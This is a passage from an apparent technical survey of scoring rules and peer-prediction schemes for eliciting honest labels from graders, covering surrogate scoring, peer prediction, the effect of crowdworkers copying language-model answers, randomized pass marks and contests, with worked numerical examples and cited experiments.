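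The next table shows how quickly the noise grows for an honest report of 0.9. The last column gives how many items the organiser needs to measure a grader's average score as precisely as one item would with perfect labels.

| Reviewer's error rate, both ways | Possible scores | Standard deviation | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 or 0.19 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.09 or 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
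| 20% | 1.26 or −0.08 | 0.58 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 1.59 or −0.41 | 0.95 | 16 |
| 40% | 2.59 or −1.41 | 1.97 | 68 |
| 45% | 4.59 or −3.41 | 3.99 | 276 |

When the two error rates add up to 1, the denominator is zero and no correction exists. For example, if a reviewer accepts 70% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, the labels carry no information about which answers are correct. If the error rates add up to more than 1, the reviewer accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones, so the labels are useful again and the formula reverses them.

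### Estimating the error rates

An organiser can measure a reviewer's error rates by having them label some gold items. Liu, Wang and Chen address a harder case, with no reviewer or gold items, where the organiser uses another grader's report as the reference label. They estimate the error rates from how often graders agree.

For example, suppose 70% of answers are correct and graders independently err 20% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. One random grader then accepts an answer 62% of the time, two graders both accept it 46% of the time, and three all accept it 36.1% of the time. These three frequencies are enough to recover the 70% and both error rates, except that the same frequencies would arise if only 30% of answers were correct and graders were wrong 80% of the time. The organiser therefore has to know whether more or less than half of the answers are correct.

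The paper tests this version on 14 datasets of human forecasts, where the true outcomes were available for comparison. Seven came from geopolitical and economic forecasting projects and seven from MIT studies with questions about state capitals, art prices and other topics. In nine of the 14, forecasters' surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with their true scores, under both the Brier and the logarithmic rule. The best of four rival methods reached that level in at most six.

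The surrogate scores were less accurate in absolute terms. When the researchers plotted them against true Brier scores, measured as errors, the fitted line had a slope of 0.79 instead of 1, so poor forecasters looked about a fifth better than they were. This matters little for choosing the best forecasters but does matter if the organiser pays by the score. The forecasts also came from existing projects, so the tests show how well the method measures accuracy, but not whether people report honestly when the method determines their pay.

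Estimating error rates from agreement fails when graders make the same mistakes. Suppose all the graders give the same verdict on every answer and are wrong on 20% of them. Two or three graders then all accept an answer as often as one grader does, so the equations give an error rate of zero.

### Errors that vary from item to item

Even with gold items, an organiser will not know the error rates exactly. If the organiser assumes a 20% error rate in both directions but the reviewer errs only 10% of the time, a grader with a belief of 0.9 does best by reporting 1. If the reviewer errs 30% of the time, the best report is 0.77.

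The same distortion arises when the average error rate is right but the reviewer's error rate varies by item. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the reviewer errs on 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, but the organiser uses the average of 20% for both. A grader who can tell them apart, and has a belief of 0.9 about an answer, maximises its expected score by reporting 1 if the item is easy and 0.70 if it is hard. Liu and Chen argue that equal error rates are a reasonable approximation and that their data support it. The approximation may be good enough for ranking forecasters, but graders who notice which items confuse the reviewer still have a reason to misreport.

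Using separate error rates for each kind of item solves the problem if the organiser knows which kinds to separate. In the earlier example of a reviewer who favours length, the organiser could correct long and short answers separately, but would need trusted labels for each group. If the reviewer accepts 40 of 100 long answers known to be incorrect, the estimated acceptance rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Every further feature, such as tone or formatting, multiplies the number of groups that need trusted labels.

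The organiser can't correct a bias they haven't thought to measure, or one shared by the experts who supply the trusted labels. If those experts also favour long answers, the reviewer's acceptance of incorrect long answers won't show up as an error, and the surrogate rule will reward graders who share the preference.

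## Scoring graders against one another when nothing can be checked

Some organisers have no trusted labels, for example because the question is a matter of taste, such as whether a comment is offensive. But they usually have several graders' reports on each item, and can score each grader by how that grader's reports relate to the others'. Economists call this peer prediction.

### The pull towards the expected majority

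The simplest scheme pays a grader whenever their label matches that of another grader picked at random. This rewards graders for guessing what others will say. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, so an expert who is paid for agreement should also answer Florida, despite knowing that the correct answer is Maine.

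Graders of equal skill have the same incentive. Suppose 80% of the answers in a batch are good, and a grader forms a "high" impression of a good answer with probability 0.8 and of a bad one with probability 0.3. A grader with a "low" impression then thinks the answer is good with probability 0.53, and expects an honest peer to say "high" with probability 0.57. The grader should therefore say "high" whatever their impression. If everyone reasons this way, every report is "high" and the organiser learns nothing.

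Paying graders for agreement can work when they have no idea in advance which rating is more common (formally, a uniform prior). With three possible ratings, a grader who sees one rating then believes a peer has a one-half chance of having seen the same one and a one-quarter chance of having seen each of the others. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) extends this idea to reviewers with some prior knowledge, provided they all share the same prior and know that they do. This condition is hard to meet when graders have seen different batches.

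### Turning a label into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows how to use proper scoring rules when reports can't be checked. The grader reports only a label. The organiser works out what a grader who honestly chose that label should expect a peer to report, then scores this implied forecast against the peer's actual report.

Now suppose that good and bad answers are equally likely, with the same chances of a "high" impression as before. A grader with a "high" impression thinks the answer is good with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or 0.727. The chance that an honest peer says "high" is then 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3, or 0.664. After a "low" impression, it is 0.411. The organiser therefore converts each report into a forecast that the peer will say "high", using 0.664 for a "high" report and 0.411 for a "low" one. The table gives a grader's expected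 Brier score when the peer is honest.

| What the grader saw | Reports "high" | Reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0.777 | 0.713 |
| "Low" | 0.694 | 0.758 |
| Did not read | 0.740 | 0.733 |

Whichever impression a grader forms, the honest label gives them the best expected score, because it produces the forecast they actually hold. Honest labelling by everyone is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no grader gains by changing only their own behaviour. An honest grader scores about 0.77 on average.

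The incentive to side with the majority also disappears. In the batch where 80% of answers are good, the two implied forecasts are 0.757 and 0.567. Both make "high" the more likely report, but a grader with a "low" impression scores better with 0.567.

Miller and colleagues note that the organiser can scale the scores to make effort worthwhile. In the example, reading raises the expected score from 0.740 to 0.768, so if reading costs a grader 2 cents, the organiser must pay about 70 cents per point to cover it.

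To calculate the forecasts, the organiser has to know how common good answers are and how often graders misjudge them. A mistake in either can reward dishonest reports. If the organiser assumes that half the answers are good when 80% are, the forecasts stay at 0.664 for a "high" report and 0.411 for a "low" one. A grader with a "low" impression expects a peer to say "high" with probability 0.567, which is closer to 0.664, so this grader expects a better score by saying "high", even if everyone else is honest.

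The organiser could estimate these numbers from past reports, but Carvalho and colleagues point out that a new task has no past reports. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning the numbers over many rounds. The scheme starts with payments that make honest reporting a grader's best strategy under a wide range of possibilities, then reduces the cost as the estimates improve. It assumes that graders care only about the current round, but a grader who thinks ahead might misreport now to change later payments.

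### Patterns that pay better than honesty

The guarantee in Miller and colleagues' scheme holds only if the other graders are honest. Suppose they all say "high" without reading. A grader who also says "high" then scores 1 − (1 − 0.664)², or about 0.89, while one who says "low" scores 0.65. Nobody gains by deviating alone, so this too is an equilibrium, and it gives a higher score than the 0.77 from honest work. It is uninformative because the reports don't depend on the items. Everyone saying "low" is another uninformative equilibrium, with a score of 0.83.

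Raising the stake doesn't help, because it increases what graders gain by saying "high" every time instead of grading honestly. At 70 cents per point, doing so already earns each grader about 8 cents more per item than honesty does, and also saves the 2-cent cost of reading the item.

Graders don't necessarily find these patterns, some of which require coordination. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes the experimental record as mixed. Three of the studies it cites found that people reported truthfully under peer-prediction schemes, while a fourth found that they settled on uninformative equilibria. Every peer-prediction scheme has such equilibria, so later work has mostly tried to make them less rewarding than honesty.

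### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it.

A grader's score has two parts. The first, for the answer, is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share of graders who gave that answer to the geometric average of the predicted shares. The second, for the prediction, deducts points according to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual shares, as under the logarithmic rule, so a grader does best by predicting honestly.

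Suppose many graders judge the same answer from the batch where 80% of answers are good. If the answer is bad, 70% of them get a "low" impression, but the average prediction for "low" is 36%, so saying "low" scores 0.65. If it is good, 20% get a "low" impression and the average prediction is 27%, so saying "low" scores −0.31. A grader with a "low" impression thinks the answer has a 0.47 probability of being bad. Their expected score is 0.14 for saying "low" and −0.28 for saying "high", so they should say "low" even though they expect most others to say "high".

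This works because people who saw "high" underestimate how common "low" is. Someone who saw "low" has evidence that the others lack, and so expects the average prediction for "low" to be too small.

With Prelec's method, the organiser does not need to know how common each label is, but the graders must still share a starting view and differ only in what they saw. The method also needs many graders per item (strictly, an infinite number, as Gao and colleagues note), while labelling projects often use three or five. Witkowski and Parkes later designed a version for small groups with yes-or-no labels. It takes one grader's forecast, raises it if a second grader says "high" or lowers it by the same amount if they say "low", and scores the adjusted forecast against a third grader's label. A second grader who saw "high" has an extra reason to expect "high" from the third, so raising the forecast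 brings it closer to what the second grader believes. This version still requires a forecast from every grader, which adds work on each item.

### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 to use each grader's reports on many items instead of asking for predictions. Two graders earn a point if they give the same item the same label, and lose a point if the first grader's label on one item matches the second's on a different item. Labels on different items match only by chance, so the score measures how much more often the graders agree than they would by chance.

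When a grader has a "low" impression of an item in the batch with 80% good answers, a peer says "high" with probability 0.57 on that item and 0.70 on a different one. Saying "high" therefore loses the grader 0.13 on average, and saying "low" gains 0.13. Graders who always say "high" score zero, because they agree as often on different items as on the same item.

The items must be similar enough that graders can't tell in advance which are likely to be good, each grader must treat them all the same way, and honest labels must tend to agree. The organiser needn't know the share of good answers or the error rates. *Correlated agreement*, a later extension to more than two labels, counts any two labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

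Kong and Schoenebeck use a more general family of scores. They estimate how often each pair of labels occurs on the same item, then measure how far this is from what two unrelated graders would produce. With P(x, y) for the observed frequency of the pair and P(x)P(y) for the frequency if the two were unrelated, the score is:

sum over all pairs of P(x, y) · f(P(x)P(y) ÷ P(x, y))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If f is minus the logarithm, the result is Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much one grader's label reveals about the other's. Graders can't raise this number by processing their impressions before reporting, because processing can lose information about the item but can't create any. For example, a grader who labels a fifth of the items by coin flip lowers their expected score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule from 0.125 to 0.100 in the batch where half the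 answers are good.

These scores need enough shared items to estimate the frequencies. They also can't detect a grader who consistently swaps the labels, since calling every good answer "low" and every bad one "high" is just as informative as labelling them correctly. Han and colleagues note that no scheme can rule out such swaps without prior knowledge. In practice, an organiser who knows the answer to even a few obvious items can easily spot the swap.

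The next table compares four patterns for the batch in which half the answers are good. The free feature in the last row could be whether an answer has an odd or even number of words, which is unrelated to its quality.

| What every grader does | Pay for agreement | Miller and colleagues' score | Agreement minus chance | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
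| Reads and swaps the labels | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Always says "high" | 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a free feature that splits the items in half | 1 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 1 |

The newer scores no longer reward graders for always giving the same label. But reporting the free feature earns four times as much as reporting honestly under one score, and more than 20 times as much under the other.

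### Why free signals defeat the repairs

Gao and colleagues built their argument on this weakness. Students can all see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, so they can agree on these features more reliably than on the quality of the argument. Earlier proofs that honesty earns the highest reward assumed that each grader sees only one thing about an item, the impression the organiser wants.

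The proof covers any scheme that scores reports only against each other and works without knowledge of how impressions are distributed. Suppose graders can see two things about each item, and the scheme would support honest reporting of either one. The scheme receives only labels, which don't show which of the two things graders reported. If it happens to pay more for the first when the organiser wants the second, graders earn more by all reporting the first. If both pay the same, but only the one the organiser wants requires reading the item, even a little effort makes the other more attractive. Reading the item and reporting honestly is then the best option only if it happens to earn enough extra to make up for the effort.

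This proof doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' scheme or Prelec's, because the first requires a known distribution and the second requires an unlimited number of graders. But knowing the distribution doesn't prevent gaming by itself, since reporting the free feature also scores higher than honest grading under Miller and colleagues' score in the table.

Free signals also explain why, as Gao and colleagues found earlier, adding peer prediction to spot checks can force an organiser to check more items. In the same batch, each point pays $1 and reading costs 2 cents. The organiser scores graders on checked items by their agreement with a label that is always right, minus the agreement expected by chance. An honest reader averages 0.25 on these items, and a grader who reports the free feature averages zero.

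First suppose unchecked items pay a flat amount. Reading is worthwhile if the checking rate times 25 cents exceeds 2 cents, so the organiser needs to check just over 8% of items, whatever the other graders do.

Suppose the organiser also pays for agreement minus chance on unchecked items. If everyone reports the free feature, each grader earns 50 cents per unchecked item. If everyone reads the items and reports honestly, each grader earns 12.5 cents per unchecked item and 25 cents per checked one, minus 2 cents per item for reading. Graders earn more as a group by being honest only when the organiser checks over 63% of items.

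The comparison between flat pay and peer prediction depends on how graders behave as a group. If the others are reading, a grader who spends 2 cents on reading gains 12.5 cents, so the organiser needs no checks. Gao and colleagues instead ask how many checks it takes to make honesty the most profitable pattern for everyone. They prove that flat pay never needs more checks than peer prediction to do this, provided the free-signal pattern would be the better-paid equilibrium if reading cost nothing and nobody checked. Every scheme they knew of that doesn't require knowing the distribution meets this condition.

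### The case for peer scores

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reached a more favourable result by instead measuring what share of items an organiser would have to check to motivate graders as well as a peer score does for the same money. A peer score with an equivalence of 50% motivates graders as well as checking half the items against the truth.

In one simulation, 50 graders each labelled 50 items, with five graders per item and four possible labels. The error rates came from a labelling task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs. Each grader's pay depended on how many others they outscored. At a moderately high level of effort, mutual-information scores and correlated agreement worked as well as checking slightly under half the items. Simple agreement, and a version that pays more for agreeing on rarer labels, did better than checking 60%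 of them. When everyone put in little effort, the peer scores were much less effective, because each grader's score then depended on noisy labels from the others.

The simulated graders always reported what they saw, so simple agreement could not pull their reports towards the majority. The results may therefore make simple agreement look better than it is.

Xu and colleagues name three assumptions that separate their work from Gao and colleagues'. First, Gao and colleagues add up pay item by item, whereas Xu and colleagues rank the graders. Second, Gao and colleagues fix the payment for a checked item, though an organiser who checks fewer items could pay more for each. Third, Gao and colleagues assume that graders who don't read the items all see the same free signal, but in the simulation a grader who makes no effort picks a label at random, independently of everyone else.

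The third assumption matters most. In the example above, multiplying all payments by ten cuts the checking rate from 8% to 0.8% under flat pay, but only from 63% to 60% with peer prediction, because the reward for reporting the free feature grows as well. Ranking doesn't remove the problem either. If graders share a fixed sum, they earn the same on average whether everyone reads or everyone reports the free feature, so reporting the feature still saves them the effort of reading. If only one grader reads, that grader will match the others less often and rank last.

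Xu and colleagues acknowledge that shared signals could still be a serious problem when they take little effort to observe. In their example, graders label language models' responses and can judge whether a response sounds authoritative more easily than whether it is true. Their results are most useful for tasks without an obvious shortcut, or for organisers who have some other reason to think that most graders are reading what they grade.

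Kong and Schoenebeck counter shortcuts by asking graders about them. In their illustration, graders can judge an essay's quality, its writing or its length. With the error rates they assume, agreement minus chance would be 0.08 for quality, 0.32 for writing and 0.50 for length, so graders would score highest by judging length, the easiest of the three. Their scheme lets a grader report their own rating and also predict the ratings of people who looked only at the writing or the length. It then rewards what the careful rating adds to these easier ones. This relies on careful graders knowing what careless ones would say, which seems reasonable for length and grammar, but the organiser or the graders have to think of each shortcut first.

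### Graders who copy an AI model

A grader can now paste an item into a chatbot and report its answer. If several graders do this, their labels agree closely even though none of them has judged the item.

Nobody has a firm figure for how often this happens. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text responses through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, so some of the others may have missed it. These figures are shares of researchers, so they don't directly measure the share of workers who use language models. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and that 34% of participants on Prolific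 admitted using them for open-ended questions.

The figures for labels could be higher or lower, and copying would be harder to detect. Among the 44 researchers, the most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion; 28 named each. Labels have no writing style, and a worker can hide fast completion by waiting before submitting.

Graders who do read can also drift towards a model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators mark which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations. Some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes using 20 themes about vaccines and health. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% when they saw the suggestions.

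All five annotators chose a suggested label 38% of the time when the interface highlighted it in advance, compared with 8% when it wasn't highlighted. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, and they failed simple comprehension questions no more often. They got no bonus for agreeing with anyone, so their pay didn't cause the shift toward suggested labels. The shift still affects a peer score, because graders agree more often without looking more carefully.

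Labels made this way also make the model look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority's using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls with missed or wrongly added labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. An organiser who used the second set as reference labels would therefore reward later graders for agreeing with GPT-4. The experiment showed annotators the suggestions openly, so we can't infer from it how people who copy in secret behave.

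### Scoring what the AI answer leaves out

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to deal with copying. The organiser also has a language model label the items, then groups the items by the model's label. Within each group, a grader gains when their label agrees with a peer's label on the same item and loses when it agrees with the peer's label on a different item.

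Suppose two graders copy every label from the organiser's model. In the group that the model labelled "high", both say "high" on every item. They agree as often on different items as on the same one, so they score zero. Without the groups, they would have scored 0.5 in a batch where the model labelled half the items "high".

Honest graders earn credit only for agreement that the model's label doesn't explain. In the batch where half the answers are good, an honest grader scores 0.125 without the groups. With them, the score falls to 0.08 if the model's labels are right 80% of the time, and to 0.024 if they are right 95% of the time. As the model gets more accurate, honest graders score less, and the organiser needs more items to tell them from copiers.

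The method needs different assumptions for different kinds of cheating. In what Zhang and colleagues call a naive strategy, a grader judges some items honestly and copies or guesses the rest. The method penalises this if honest graders agree with each other, within the groups, more than copiers agree with honest graders or with other copiers. A more elaborate strategy is to read each item and answer "yes" if either the grader or the model would. The guarantee against such combinations requires that, once the organiser knows their own model's label, a copier's label adds almost no information about the truth or about other copiers' labels.

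Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions on two datasets with five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the copier and the organiser used the same model, the weaker assumption held. The stronger one generally failed even then, because a model's repeated answers had more in common than one sample could explain. On comparisons between pairs of model answers, GPT-4's labels were at first more closely related to a human's than two experts' labels were to each other. After sorting by GPT-4's own labels, the two experts' labels were more closely related to each other than GPT-4's were to a human's.

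To test whether the score could detect cheats, the researchers replaced some real workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly drawn real worker outscored a randomly drawn simulated cheat, averaged over different mixtures of cheats. A figure of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within AI-label groups |
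|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive or not | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic or not | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference between two answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting by the model's labels made little difference on the first three tasks but a large difference on preference labels, which developers use to train language models. It helped most with the hardest mixtures. In the worst tenth of cases on the preference data, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, which means it rated cheats above honest workers. The corresponding cutoff for the new score was 0.77.

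The test treats every original worker as honest, though some may have cheated or drawn hard items, and some scored below the average cheat. An organiser who withheld pay based on this score would therefore punish some people who had done the work. The test also measures detection, using simulated cheats who didn't respond to the scoring. Real cheats could switch to a model that the organiser hasn't tried, and when the cheat's model differed from the organiser's, the copied labels often kept much of their relationship to honest labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that catching graders who mix their own judgement with a model's may take a substantial number of trusted labels.

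## Turning scores into pay: risk, thresholds, rankings and collusion

Under a strictly proper rule, honesty gives the highest expected score. But graders want what the score brings them, such as money, a bonus or first place in a ranking. If that benefit doesn't rise linearly with the score, a dishonest report may serve them better.

### Graders who dislike risk

Suppose an organiser pays $1 times the Brier score, and a grader values money by its square root, so that four times the pay is worth only twice as much to them. Such a grader shades reports towards one half, where the two possible payments are closer together. At a belief of 0.7, they choose the q that maximises:

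0.7·√(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.3·√(1 − q²)

The best report is about 0.65. Graders with the same attitude and beliefs of 0.9 and 0.99 would report about 0.83 and 0.96.

The shading shrinks when the score is a small part of the total the grader is considering. If the organiser adds a flat $10, the same grader does best by reporting 0.696. A grader who considers the total pay for 100 such items, rather than each item separately, also reports very close to 0.7. The problem is therefore worst when a few checked items carry large stakes.

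If the organiser knew how a grader felt about risk, they could adjust the pay to match. Paying the square of the Brier score makes the square-root grader honest, because the square root of the squared score is just the score. But a grader with a belief of 0.7 who doesn't mind risk would then do best by reporting 1, which earns 70 cents on average against 66 cents for honesty. So the organiser would have to measure each grader's attitude to risk separately. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, describe a method by Offerman and colleagues for doing this, in which the organiser first asks people about events with known probabilities, then uses their errors to correct their later reports. This takes extra time, and Hossain and Okui point out that a person's attitude to risk may differ between the two stages.

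### Pass marks

A fixed bonus can distort reports far more than a dislike of risk does. Suppose the organiser pays a bonus on every item where the grader scores at least 0.95. A grader who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being correct can't earn the bonus by honestly reporting 0.7, because the best possible score for that report is 0.91. Reporting 0.8 scores 0.96 if the answer is correct, which gives the grader a 70% chance of the bonus by their own estimate.

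Averaging scores over a batch reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose a grader judges ten answers, each with an independent 0.7 chance of being correct, and needs an average score of at least 0.84 to pass. If the grader reports 0.7 for every answer, at least nine must be correct, which happens 15% of the time. Reporting 0.8 for every answer lowers the number needed to eight and raises the chance of passing to 38%.

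A lenient pass mark pushes reports the other way, toward 0.5. A report of 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever the label, so if the pass mark is 0.75, a grader who writes 0.5 on every item is certain to pass, while the honest grader in the example passes only 85% of the time. Writing 0.5 also requires no reading, so this pass mark removes the incentive for effort as well as for honesty.

### Drawing the pass mark at random

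The distortion comes from the grader knowing where the pass mark is. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) uses a random pass mark instead. The grader reports a probability, and once the label is known, the organiser draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the grader's squared error is below that number, they win a fixed prize. Otherwise they get a smaller prize or nothing.

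A squared error of 0.09 has a 0.91 chance of falling below the random number, so the chance of winning equals the Brier score. An honest report at a belief of 0.7 therefore wins 79% of the time, and no other report wins more often.

Attitude to risk drops out because only two payments are possible. Write u(win) and u(lose) for how much the grader values each of them. The expected value of taking part is:

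u(lose) + (chance of winning) × (u(win) − u(lose))

As long as the grader prefers winning to losing, their expected utility rises in a straight line with the chance of winning, so a cautious grader and a gambler should both report honestly. The method works for other questions too. For example, if the organiser compares the absolute error with the random number, the grader should report their median. However, the random number's range must cover every possible error, so the logarithmic rule, which has unlimited penalties, needs a limit on reports first.

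The prize makes pay more variable. With $1 at stake and a belief of 0.7, an honest grader's pay has a standard deviation of 41 cents per item, compared with 18 cents under the ordinary Brier score. Graders who dislike risk may want higher average pay to compensate, even though their dislike of risk no longer changes what they report.

Hossain and Okui's earlier version describes a test with 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw how many balls of each colour were in an urn of 100 and stated the probability of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, they played one round for money under each rule. The quadratic rule paid 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. The binarised rule added 600 yen for a win and deducted 200 yen for a loss, which gives an honest student the same pay on average.

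The mean squared error was 106 under the binarised rule and 170 under the quadratic rule, so typical errors were about 10 and 13 percentage points. More risk-averse students shaded their reports more under the quadratic rule, but the researchers found no such relationship under the binarised rule. Neither rule produced fully honest reports. When the true probability rose by 10 points, reports rose by about 9.2 points on average under the binarised rule and 8.4 under the quadratic rule, and a statistical test rejected honest reporting in both cases.

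### When graders see the odds

Danz and colleagues tested the binarised rule in Pittsburgh, changing only what participants knew about it. In each of ten rounds, a participant learned the chance (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%) that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one. The participant was first asked to report this chance on a slider. This first report required no judgement, so the researchers could count any other number as a false report.

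Everyone was told that accurate reporting gave the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw, for every position of the slider, the chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue. A second group saw the same figures and had a calculator that combined them into an overall chance. A third got only a short verbal description of how the random draws decided the prize. A fourth got no further details. The last two columns of the table cover the rounds where the true chance was not 50%.

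| What participants learned | False reports, all rounds | False reports, true chance not 50% | Reports that moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Half the participants reported the true chance in all ten rounds without details, compared with 15% with the full figures. The calculator seems to have helped, though the overall drop from 41.5% to 32.5% could be due to chance. If it did help, some of the false reports came from participants who couldn't combine the two figures into one.

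Others seem to have wanted insurance. Someone who is 99% sure of red but reports 89% lowers their chance of winning by about one percentage point if the urn is red, and raises it from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue. This trade slightly lowers their overall chance of winning, but it looks generous on the screen. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

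A separate group of 162 people chose directly among 11 pairs of lottery tickets with the same odds, without being asked for a probability. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a pair that was too evenly balanced. Confusion about what a probability report means can't explain this, so the odds themselves must be part of the problem.

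Another group started without details and learned their winning chances only after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In the last two rounds where the true chance was not 50%, 27.5% of reports moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the centre. These figures don't quite fit Danz and colleagues' interpretation of the rise as a growing pull towards the centre. Feedback made reports less accurate, but apparently in a different way from the figures on the slider.

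Graders rarely have a known probability to copy, so results on harder judgements matter more for them. After the first report in each round, participants saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and revised their estimate. When the evidence pointed moderately one way, those who saw the figures reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% of cases for those who got no details.

In an online experiment, the researchers also asked students how likely they were to have come first in a small arithmetic tournament. Without figures, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well, but the gap fell to 4 points with figures, too small to distinguish from zero. An organiser comparing graders or items could miss real differences in the same way.

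It isn't clear how much of this comes from attitudes to risk. Danz and colleagues measured these attitudes and found that they didn't predict who misreported under either the binarised rule or the ordinary quadratic one. This disagrees with Hossain and Okui's result for the quadratic rule. Showing the figures also raised false reports under the quadratic rule, from 25.6% to 39.2% where the true chance was not 50%. Other methods may have the same weakness. Sun (2022) reports in conference slides, *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, that false reports also rose when participants learned the incentives behind another common method, called BDM. The time they spent on the task didn't change.

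### What to tell graders

An organiser who wants accurate probabilities is therefore safest giving short instructions. The organiser can truthfully tell graders that accurate reports give them the best chance of the prize, describe in words how the draw works, and provide the formula on request. In the group without details, one participant in 60 asked for it. Showing the payoff change as the grader moves a slider is probably a mistake. Feedback should perhaps include the correct label, which can help graders learn, but leave out the winning chance that their report earned.

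Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice, because a proper rule is supposed to use incentives to get people to tell the truth. If people report more honestly when they can't see the incentives, something else is producing the honesty, perhaps just a willingness to follow instructions. That may be enough for copying a known number, but the experiments don't test whether it would keep a grader reading long answers carefully for weeks. The advice also doesn't protect against graders who work out the formula or find it online.

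They suggest instead asking for less information and making pay depend more sharply on the answer. An organiser could ask for the most likely label and pay only if it is correct, or ask whether the probability is above a threshold that matters for a decision. Graders then lose more by making mistakes and have less room to insure themselves, but the organiser no longer learns their exact beliefs. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs all discourage honest reports in practice.

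### Prizes for the best grader

Ranking graders also sets a pass mark, which depends on the other graders' scores. Suppose ten graders all believe that an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, and the organiser gives a prize to the highest scorer, drawing lots to break ties. If everyone is honest, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 0.71, their expected Brier score falls by 0.0001, but their chance of the prize rises to 70% because they beat all the others whenever the answer is correct.

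The others can respond by exaggerating further, until everyone reports 1. A grader who then reports anything lower wins alone if the answer is incorrect, which has a 30% chance, while reporting 1 like everyone else gives a 10% chance of winning. The best report thus depends on what the grader expects rivals to report, so the organiser can't infer the graders' beliefs from their reports.

Longer batches weaken the effect. With 20 such answers and nine honest rivals, a grader who reports 0.71 for every answer wins if at least 15 are correct, which happens 42% of the time. In practice rivals' reports differ, so this small exaggeration would gain less. But a grader who is behind the likely winner still has a reason to gamble.

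A contest can keep honesty optimal by making the winner partly random, as the binarised rule does. With m graders and scores between 0 and 1, the organiser can give each grader this chance of the prize:

1/m + (own score − average of the others' scores) ÷ m

The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A grader can't change the others' scores, so the only way to improve their own chance of winning is to raise their expected score, which under a strictly proper rule means reporting their honest judgement. Because there is only one prize, their attitude to risk doesn't matter.

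Skill has very little effect on who wins this contest. If one of ten graders averages 0.85 and the rest average 0.79, the best grader's chance of winning is 10.6%. To make skill matter more, the organiser can hold a separate draw for each item, give the winner a point and award the prize to whoever has the most points. Honesty remains the best choice if graders regard the items' labels as unrelated, since an extra point always helps. But even over 1,000 items, the best grader expects about 106 points and each rival about 99, while luck typically shifts each total by nearly 10.

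The organiser can also pay each grader the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. This keeps the rule strictly proper for the same reason, as long as graders can't see one another's reports. If three graders have reported 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, a fourth who sees those reports can submit their average, 0.6, without reading the answer, and will beat the others' average score by 0.047 whether or not the answer is correct. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes this weakness in betting schemes that pay by relative score.

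### Why graders gain by averaging their reports

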